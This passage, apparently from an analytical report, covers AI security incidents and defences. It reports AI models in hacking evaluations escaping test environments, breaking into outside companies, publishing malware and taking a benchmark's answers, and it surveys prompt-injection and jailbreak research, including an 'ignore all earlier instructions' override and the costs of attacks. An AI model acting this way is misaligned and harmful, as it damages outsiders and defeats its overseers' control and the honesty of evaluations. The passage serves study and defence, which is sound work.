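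### Models that attacked outsiders during tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. This kind of break-in had no close precedent. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public.

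Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was its own models. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, after making them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models broke out of an isolated test environment, got into Hugging Face's systems and took the benchmark's answers from a database there. Security staff at both companies had noticed the activity on their own systems. OpenAI later found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It called the incident unprecedented and deactivated the unreleased model.

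OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

Four of the six runs affected the same company, where the models obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In another run, a model published malicious software, which 15 outside computers downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those computers belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. The sixth run ended when the model concluded that the application it had broken into was real. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had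 noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left a connection open. So in July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

A later, more thorough assessment changed that judgement. Anthropic's researchers restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their task recklessly. The model that stopped on its own may have done so by luck, since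 it carried on in most of the reruns.

Other tests led to similar incidents. Meta said its model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, CTV News reported. In a case from late July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given the models internet access. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's finding that models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. All the attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

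### About two incidents per 100,000 runs

Anthropic's review makes it possible to calculate a rate, which is rare in this field. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is

3 / 141,006 ≈ 2.1 per 100,000 runs.

Counting affected runs instead of incidents doubles the figure to 4.3 per 100,000. Even if the three incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs. The denominator is a bigger problem because it could reasonably be much larger or smaller.

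Anthropic's first search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Counting that incident without counting the omitted runs would raise the rate to 2.8 per 100,000, which would be too high. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 0.8 per 100 million, over 2,500 times lower than the first rate. But most of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacking a computer, so the lower rate is a poor measure of the risk of a hacking test.

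Even 141,006 runs may be far too large a denominator. A model can attack an outsider by this route only if a connection is open, and it is most likely to do so if it can't solve the task inside the test environment. If only 1% of the runs met both conditions, the rate would be six in about 1,410, or 0.4%, which is a hundred times the rate for all the runs. The British institute's figure of 10 in 122 is 8%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run. However, the institute counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful intrusions, and the institute's figure comes from the one evaluation where it found a problem.

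It is more informative to split the rate into two parts:

incidents per run = share of runs with a way out × chance that the model attacks an outsider when it has one.

Anthropic estimated something close to the second part by recreating the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If one run in 10,000 offered a similar way out, there would be about 8 incidents per 100,000 runs with Mythos 5 and about 3 with the newer models. Models may behave differently outside a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about the result.

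The first part can change quickly. Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. If access stays off, the old rate will be much too high for the same tests. But the rate may not fall to zero, because OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that had no direct internet access.

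Counting runs also treats short and long tests as equal. The seven affected runs at Anthropic each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that works for a day has far more opportunities to reach an outside system than one that finishes in ten minutes, so a rate per hour of work would be more useful as models take on longer tasks.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The table groups all the incidents that each organisation found in its own tests into one case. It leaves out METR's near miss in May because the attackers obtained nothing.

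| Case | Main cause | Possible at an ordinary software company? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Not public | Yes |
| Claude Code source | Publishing mistake | Yes |
| LiteLLM and Mercor | Supplier's software | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Contractor's access | Yes |
| METR's key | Exposed credential | Yes |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Supplier's software | Yes |
| OpenAI engineer | Insider (alleged) | Yes |
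| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Models broke out of a test | No |
| Anthropic's models | Supplier's misconfiguration | No |
| Meta's model | Supplier's misconfiguration | No |
| UK institute's test | Models misused access they were given | No |

Contractors, credentials, suppliers or configuration mistakes (including the Claude Code release) were the main cause in seven of the eleven cases. Only the four cases in which models attacked outsiders depended on anything specific to AI. Counting each of Anthropic's four incidents separately would change these figures to ten of fourteen and seven of fourteen, raising the share of AI-specific cases from about a third to a half.

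A supplier or contractor was the main cause in five of the eleven cases (45%), which is close to the 48% of ordinary breaches in which Verizon found a third party involved. With only eleven cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 77%, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

"Supplier's misconfiguration" also describes only part of what happened in the Anthropic and Meta tests. Anthropic believes that the intended network isolation would have prevented its incidents. But an ordinary company that leaves a test machine connected to the internet mainly risks someone breaking in, while the danger in these tests was that the model would break into somebody else's systems. Breach statistics can help estimate how often people make the configuration mistake, but not how often a model uses it to break into other systems.

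AI was also involved in some cases that could have happened without it. Cathedral's agents did work that skilled people could have done, though perhaps not as quickly. An AI wrote the faulty app that exposed METR's key, but human programmers have made similar mistakes for decades. AI could therefore increase the number of breaches by letting attackers make more attempts, without creating new kinds of breach.

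These cases are mostly less alarming than "AI company breached" sounds. None involved a confirmed theft of model weights. The people who entered Anthropic's business systems were researchers working under a bounty programme, and nobody broke in to obtain the source code of Claude Code. But the OpenAI forum and Anthropic's Slack both held conversations about unreleased research, so those two intrusions are better evidence that outsiders can reach research insights than that they can reach the weights.

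### A record that depends on who looks

These are some of the best-known cases, and reporters are more likely to cover an AI that escapes from a test than a stolen password. AI-specific cases therefore probably make up a larger share of this sample than of all incidents at AI companies.

The dates of the announcements are also a poor guide to when the incidents happened. OpenAI, Anthropic, the British institute and Meta all disclosed incidents within about two weeks, but Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January, and it began searching only because OpenAI had published its own case. After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern. A cluster like this can appear when companies start looking for incidents, much as better tools for finding flaws increased the number of CVE records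 without making software worse.

Companies that disclose voluntarily also choose what to leave out. A week after Hugging Face's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had published the exact date of the attack. Without dates, outsiders can't tell how long the intruder had access. Fortune also reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, and OpenAI said it would publish a technical report after its review. Companies that are better at detecting incidents have more to disclose, which makes them look less secure, so ranking companies by disclosed incidents could reverse their true order.

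Public databases built from news reports do not solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents. It appears to have entered the Meta case twice on the same day, so anyone counting entries would count one incident as two. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the outside company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred.

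Incidents caused by models could become easier to count than ordinary breaches, because a developer can keep a transcript of everything its model did during a test. Anthropic found intrusions in its transcripts that the victims had missed. But searching transcripts takes a lot of work. Anthropic's wider review flagged 9.2 million of them for a second look, which was too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them.

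### Reporting rules for a usable series

Existing and proposed rules mostly require companies to report what they already know. The Next Web notes that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. The Next Web points out that each of these duties begins only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be very expensive. A company could save money and avoid bad publicity by not looking for incidents.

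A better rule would require developers and their evaluation partners to search their test records at fixed intervals and report the result even when they find nothing. A base rate requires these reports of zero, because without them a company that had no incidents looks the same as one that didn't check. Auditors could measure how well the search works by hiding known examples in the records. If a search found 15 of 20 planted examples, it would be catching about 75%, and three real findings would suggest about four incidents in total. Auditors would also have to check which records the company searched, since Anthropic missed its fourth incident by leaving out a set of runs.

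Each report would need a denominator that measures exposure to the risk. For tests of models, that means the number of runs and hours of work, broken down by whether the model could reach the internet, whether the usual safeguards were on and who built the test environment. Companies should report failed attempts separately from successful intrusions. With those figures, a forecaster could compare Anthropic's six runs with the British institute's ten without guessing how many of the runs tested had internet access.

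For intrusions by people, reporting rules should cover stolen research and unauthorised use of a model as well as personal data. A rule limited to personal data would have missed the 2023 theft from OpenAI's forum. Suppliers should report too, because one contractor or testing company may serve several competing developers. Each incident should have a single reference number, like a CVE ID, so that reports from the developer, the supplier and the victim aren't counted as three incidents. Its record should also give separate dates for when the incident began, was detected and became public. A regulator could keep sensitive details confidential and still publish the totals.

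Even with good rules, it would take time to estimate the rate precisely. If incidents are independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√n of the estimate, where n is the number of incidents. Eleven comparable incidents would give a margin of about 59%, and reducing it to 30% would take about 43 incidents. Near misses such as METR's in May could provide useful data sooner because they are probably much more common than successful attacks. They also show which defences came close to failing.

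## Whether flaws in a model's behaviour can be patched like bugs

After an attack or near miss involving ordinary software, engineers can usually find the faulty code, change it and repeat the attack to check that it now fails. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of staged attacks on Microsoft's AI products, describes one such repair. A service that processed videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free video component, and a specially made video file could give an attacker access to the company's internal systems. The service's developers installed a newer version and cut the component off from the network. An ordinary patch worked because the flaw was in FFmpeg, not in the product's AI model.

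Flaws in the model's own behaviour are harder to repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would work, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. No faulty line of code explains the answer. The developer can train the model on examples of refusing, which adjusts numbers throughout the model, or add a filter that checks prompts and answers. Either method usually makes the harmful answer less likely but not impossible. If retraining cuts a prompt's chance of success from 50% to 1%, an attacker who tries it 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

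### Commands and data

Web developers once had a similar problem with SQL, the language that programs use to give commands to databases. A website that looks up a customer might build its SQL command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor could then type SQL instead of a name, and the database would run it, an attack called SQL injection. The lasting fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

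David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix has no equivalent inside a language model. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the CV as data or training the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, but neither method creates a boundary that the model cannot cross. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

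Other researchers put the boundary in the system around the model, where ordinary code limits what the system can do, whatever the model writes. David C also recommends this, and cites two 2025 papers on such designs, by Debenedetti and colleagues and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. One simple rule is that a model should have only a stranger's privileges while it processes that stranger's text. Under this rule, an assistant that reads a stranger's email could not then send out private files, however persuasive the email was.

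This limits the damage from an injection without preventing it, since the email could still make the assistant write a false summary. It also rules out some useful products, such as an assistant that pays the invoices in someone's inbox, because they have to act on text from strangers. The lesson from SQL therefore applies best to tasks for which a developer can list the permitted actions in advance. For other tasks, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

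SQL injection also took a long time to fix. Hackers first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

### When finding and fixing is enough

A developer who can't separate commands from data can still keep finding attacks and blocking them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this would eventually block every attack. They assume a fixed number of possible attacks, N, and repeated rounds of testing. Each attack that still works must have at least some minimum chance, ε, of being found in every round. Repairs must work, and later updates must not undo them. Then

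P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N × (1 − ε)^t.

If there are 1,000 attacks and testers have a 1% chance of finding each one per round, they need about 990 rounds to be 95% confident that none remains. But if there are 100,000 attacks and the testers do no more work per round, the chance of finding each one falls to 0.01%, and they need about 145,000 rounds. Repairs that block whole families of attacks would reduce that number a lot.

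A small, stable program can come close to meeting these conditions, but language models often don't, because further training can weaken earlier protections, and longer inputs or new tools make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of attacks keeps growing, a developer may eventually block each attack without ever having all of them blocked at the same time.

### Attackers who adapt

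Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which can make it look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. The defences included carefully worded instructions, extra training, filters and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that held up better than most, still failed 71% of the time.

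Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tests, the people collectively beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people because a test counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

The study shows that attackers can beat these defences, but not what resources they would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed the attacks a large amount of computing power. Their automated attack on the filters also used the filters' confidence scores, which a company could hide from real attackers. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

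Public competitions give a better idea of how many attempts an attacker needs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan AI hosted in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical assistant that must not reveal other patients' records. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The paper gives an average of 12.7% because it counts user sessions instead of attempts. Attacks hidden in outside material, which most resemble SQL injection, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model.

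*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so these aren't real-world attack rates.

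The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This could have happened even if each model had only one weakness, because nobody repaired the models during the competition and a slightly reworded copy of a successful attack counted as a new success.

The average rates also hide large differences between scenarios. Competitors made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but broke it in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30. The model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, so a company can't assume the 0.5% rate applies to its own use of the model.

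Different companies' models also share weaknesses. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One flaw in Log4j similarly exposed thousands of products, but no single group of volunteers can write a fix for all the models, as Log4j's volunteers could for those products.

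### Hours, queries and dollars

Even if developers can't remove these flaws, they may be able to make them harder to find. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found one in every system it had tested. This took 10 minutes for one leading model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which required a new attack.

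This is an increase of about 40 times. If each figure comes from a single search with a constant chance of success per hour, two equally strong models would differ this much less than 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no improvement to about 1,600 times.

Both figures are for biological misuse, which companies defend against unusually well. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads AISI's team of attackers, says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more capable. That supports the view that companies can improve security by investing in it, at least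 for the subjects they choose to protect. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team later got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is close to the earlier seven hours, but that figure was for biological misuse, so the comparison doesn't show that progress has stopped.

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for one kind of safeguard, a set of classifiers that check conversations for dangerous material and block it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions by the number of serious flaws that paid testers found. Testers found 13 flaws in 695,000 queries to an older version, and two in 226,000 queries to a newer version that reads each answer together with the question. The newer version's rate was about half as high, but if both versions were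 equally weak, testers would still find two or fewer flaws in the newer one about a quarter of the time.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. This implies, with 95% confidence, that testers of similar skill would find at most about one per 570 hours. More skilled attackers may do better. Testers in the bounty programme had failed to find a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. AISI also reports developing a fully automated attack that works against Anthropic's classifiers. More than 3,700 hours of human attempts against those classifiers had produced only one complete success.

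A developer can always make a classifier harder to beat by having it refuse more requests, so its resistance to attack means little unless the developer also reports how often it blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's classifiers seem to have improved on both measures. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the first generation refused 0.38%.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the cost of an attack in dollars. In July 2026 their team at FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects. They found 63 universal combinations for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing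 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for either model by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

Those costs are for an attacker who combines techniques at random. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 worked on Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind that defeated the 12 published defences. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound for one cheap method, and a better method might cost less.

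On the leaderboard, ten expert-chosen combinations worked on biological requests to Grok 4.3, and none worked on Grok 4.5. In every other subject, the newer model was about as easy to jailbreak or easier, which suggests that any repair for biology didn't carry over. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before using them, because developers block the exact wording of popular ones while the underlying technique often still works. elspood's client made the same mistake with its website filters.

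### What software history suggests

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that AI developers are repeating old mistakes. Safety fine-tuning is extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The paper compares it and related problems with six cases from computer security.

| Problem in AI | Counterpart in computing | Lesson |
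|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Memory corruption | Keep commands and data apart |
| Search for new jailbreaks | Search for zero-days | Make attacks cost more relative to defences |
| Safety training added at the end | Internet routing, designed without security | Build security in from the start |
| Models that score well without doing the intended task | Network operators that announce false routes | Check results separately |
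| Models that behave differently under test | Malware that detects a test machine | Don't rely on isolated tests |
| Failures that would be catastrophic | Spacecraft software | Use mathematical proof |

Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep succeeding until developers find more principled defences. They say, for example, that for 22 months a short instruction to ignore all earlier instructions could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models. OpenAI eventually trained its models to resist this well-known attack.

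The comparison with mathematical proof is the weakest. The proof of seL4 works because its designers could state exactly what the kernel should do. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that human intentions are hard to express formally, and nobody has defined a harmful answer precisely enough for a proof to use. A proof could still cover the ordinary code that limits what a model is allowed to do.

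Bullwinkel and colleagues are more optimistic, though they accept that no AI system will ever be completely secure. They cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will produce it. They conclude that the aim should be to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and expect prompt injection to come largely under control, as they think buffer overflows have, a kind of memory-safety flaw that was common in the early 2000s.

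The two papers draw opposite lessons from the same history. Williams-King and colleagues say that decades of research on protecting memory-unsafe languages had little success, and that the lasting solutions were proof and memory-safe languages. Android's experience with Rust supports them on this point. If prompt injection follows the same path, repeated repairs will make attacks harder for a while, but a large and lasting drop in successful attacks will require a different design.

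### Turning hours into a base rate

Patch latency is useful to forecasters because it measures the same thing in thousands of organisations. The number of hours testers take to break a model is harder to compare, because it depends on their skill and tools, the subject and the definition of success. It also measures how long a flaw takes to find rather than to fix, so its closest counterpart in ordinary software is Rescorla's average time to discovery.

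Even the number of hours testers spend can be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that testers spent 4,720 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's safeguard, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An average can also leave out failed searches, as in Cunningham and colleagues' study, where four universal jailbreaks for the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find, excluding the time of testers who found none.

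With better data, a forecaster could still calculate a rate. Let H be the hours that attackers spend on a model each year, and h the average number of hours per new jailbreak, including failed searches. The rate is then r = H/h. If each jailbreak works for L years before the developer blocks it, and discoveries are independent,

share of time with a working jailbreak = 1 − exp(−r·L).

The table assumes, for illustration, that attackers spend 10,000 hours a year.

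| Hours per new jailbreak | Chance of at least one in a year | Time exposed if blocking takes 30 days | Time exposed if blocking takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 24% |
| 3,700 | 93% | 20% | 0.7% |

Fast repairs help little if attackers can find a new jailbreak in an afternoon, but they help a lot once jailbreaks are hard to find. Faster repair doesn't change the chance that attackers find at least one jailbreak. Majumdar and Chavan's simulations similarly show that it can shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

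H is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody outside the companies can count the hours that attackers spend, and even the companies see only the attempts they recognise. L is also uncertain, since an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may use it for months. An attacker who wants dangerous information can use whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak, so that model matters more than the average. But hijacking a particular company's assistant requires beating the model that the company uses.

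A controlled series of tests could show whether repairs are leaving fewer attacks to find. Testers would attack each new version of a model with the best tools available at the time and the same time limit. They would report failed searches, repeat old attacks to see whether earlier repairs had lasted, and include subjects and techniques that the developer had not specifically trained against. Distinguishing a doubling of h from chance would take about 16 independent jailbreaks of each version. If h kept rising over several versions, in every subject and against improving tools, flaws in the model's behaviour would be running out much as bugs do in a carefully maintained program. If h rose only for biological requests, or fell back whenever someone automated a new attack, developers would be in an arms race, and a forecaster should not expect past improvements to last.

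## What the record says about theft of model weights by states

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, so they don't need a jailbreak. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reports that the non-profit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. An unrestricted copy of a much stronger model could be very valuable to a government. Most breach statistics, however, describe financially motivated criminals rather than governments.

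A government that wants a frontier model has only a few companies to choose from, so it is more likely to keep trying than a criminal, who can give up on one company and try thousands of others. The government can still pick the least protected of the few, so if one company has excellent security, it may steal a model that is almost as good from a rival.

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows how selective state spies can be. Intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the update, but the intruders broke further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or about 0.6% of those organisations. That rate would badly understate the risk to an organisation whose secrets Russia particularly wanted.

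### Thirty-eight routes and five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed study of how someone might steal weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorts attackers into five categories by resources and lists 38 routes to the weights. Most routes are included because someone had already used them successfully in a real attack. A few are included because several experts reported secret cases, or because most experts thought a new method was likely to work. The routes range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to planting a job candidate, picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and military takeover.

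The experts then helped score each route's feasibility for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation could make that route work against an average technology company with basic security. A theft usually takes several such steps, so the score isn't the chance of stealing the weights. The researchers combined numbers and comments into a rough consensus rather than a strict average, and discarded any claim that a route was infeasible if similar attackers had already used it.

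Only eight of the 38 routes were feasible for states but not for weaker attackers, so ordinary breach records contain evidence about many of the ways a state might get in. They are less useful for estimating how often a state would succeed, and the experts disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones.

RAND used the scores to help define five security levels, one for each category of attacker.

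| Level | Attackers a company can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits outgoing data |
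| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Some still need years of research |

Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, so a company could adopt several level 4 measures and still fall short of level 3 because it lacks one basic protection.

### Where the companies stand

Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

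Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had already said in August that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. The company had designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not these attackers.

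The ratings seem to have hardly moved in almost three years, although the 2024 figure was one person's guess. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) nonetheless describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026 because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A company that keeps adding machines and AI agents may have to do this much just to keep the same rating.

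The companies are also guarding against spies who might enter their offices or join their staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees, and told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs. These precautions are evidence that the companies take espionage seriously, but not that the precautions work.

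Level 5 is much further away. Ladish cites a RAND estimate that some of the necessary research could take up to five years, so work begun in early 2024 might finish in 2029. Ladish guesses that reaching it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this alone would fall behind its competitors, so Ladish favours a partnership with government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that someone should require them to.

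### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Stolen research insights could save a rival a lot of computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a thief who obtained two years of progress could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing. One company's secrets would probably save less than this, because the estimate also includes published methods.

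The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for research insights, which match the five for weights. The lowest two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The highest two involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures could slow research a lot, since researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's results.

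A company might therefore reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. But a thief can work out some of those insights by studying stolen weights.

### Thefts from well-defended targets

Forecasters would have a less severe reference class problem if they compared AI companies with organisations that tried hard to protect secrets governments wanted. The best-known cases are discouraging. According to Ladish, the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter cost more than $50 billion, and Chinese hackers stole many of the designs. The hackers got in through less secure contractors and used that access to reach other companies. AI companies also depend on many suppliers, and Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing from providers with uneven security.

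Stolen model weights take much less work to exploit than stolen designs for a fighter jet, which are of limited use to a thief who can't build one. RAND cites a cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief would still need suitable chips, but far fewer than training requires.

Intelligence agencies have also lost their own secrets. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Attackers used one of them in the 2017 NotPetya campaign. The NSA's loss harmed companies that had no part in protecting the tools, as a theft of weights might. Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw a month before the group published that tool, but no patch could disable a stolen copy of a model.

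Ladish's other example is the theft of 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including answers people had given to get security clearances. The CIA kept its staff records elsewhere, but that didn't protect its officers. They often posed as diplomats, so a diplomat missing from the stolen files could be a spy. According to Ladish, the US had to withdraw officers from several countries.

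All these cases are famous because the thieves succeeded, and secrets that were kept get less attention. During the Second World War, for example, thousands of people at Bletchley Park helped Britain read Germany's coded messages. Germany didn't find out during the war, and the British public learned the full story only in the 1970s. However, a Soviet agent passed some of the decoded messages to Moscow.

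Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also kept a research insight secret for more than twenty years. Its mathematicians had invented a form of public-key cryptography by 1973, but the agency didn't reveal this until 1997. The secret lost its value long before that, because outside researchers had published the same ideas by 1977. Secrecy can stop a rival from stealing an insight but not from discovering it independently, and AI companies are all working on similar problems.

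The public record also leaves out thefts that nobody discovered or announced. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish similarly notes that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records don't match any publicly disclosed attack. The famous cases show that expensive protection can fail, but nobody can calculate a theft rate from them, because the record is missing both successful and failed attacks.

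### What zero known thefts can rule out

There is so far no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* stated that no such case was known as of December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described earlier is one.

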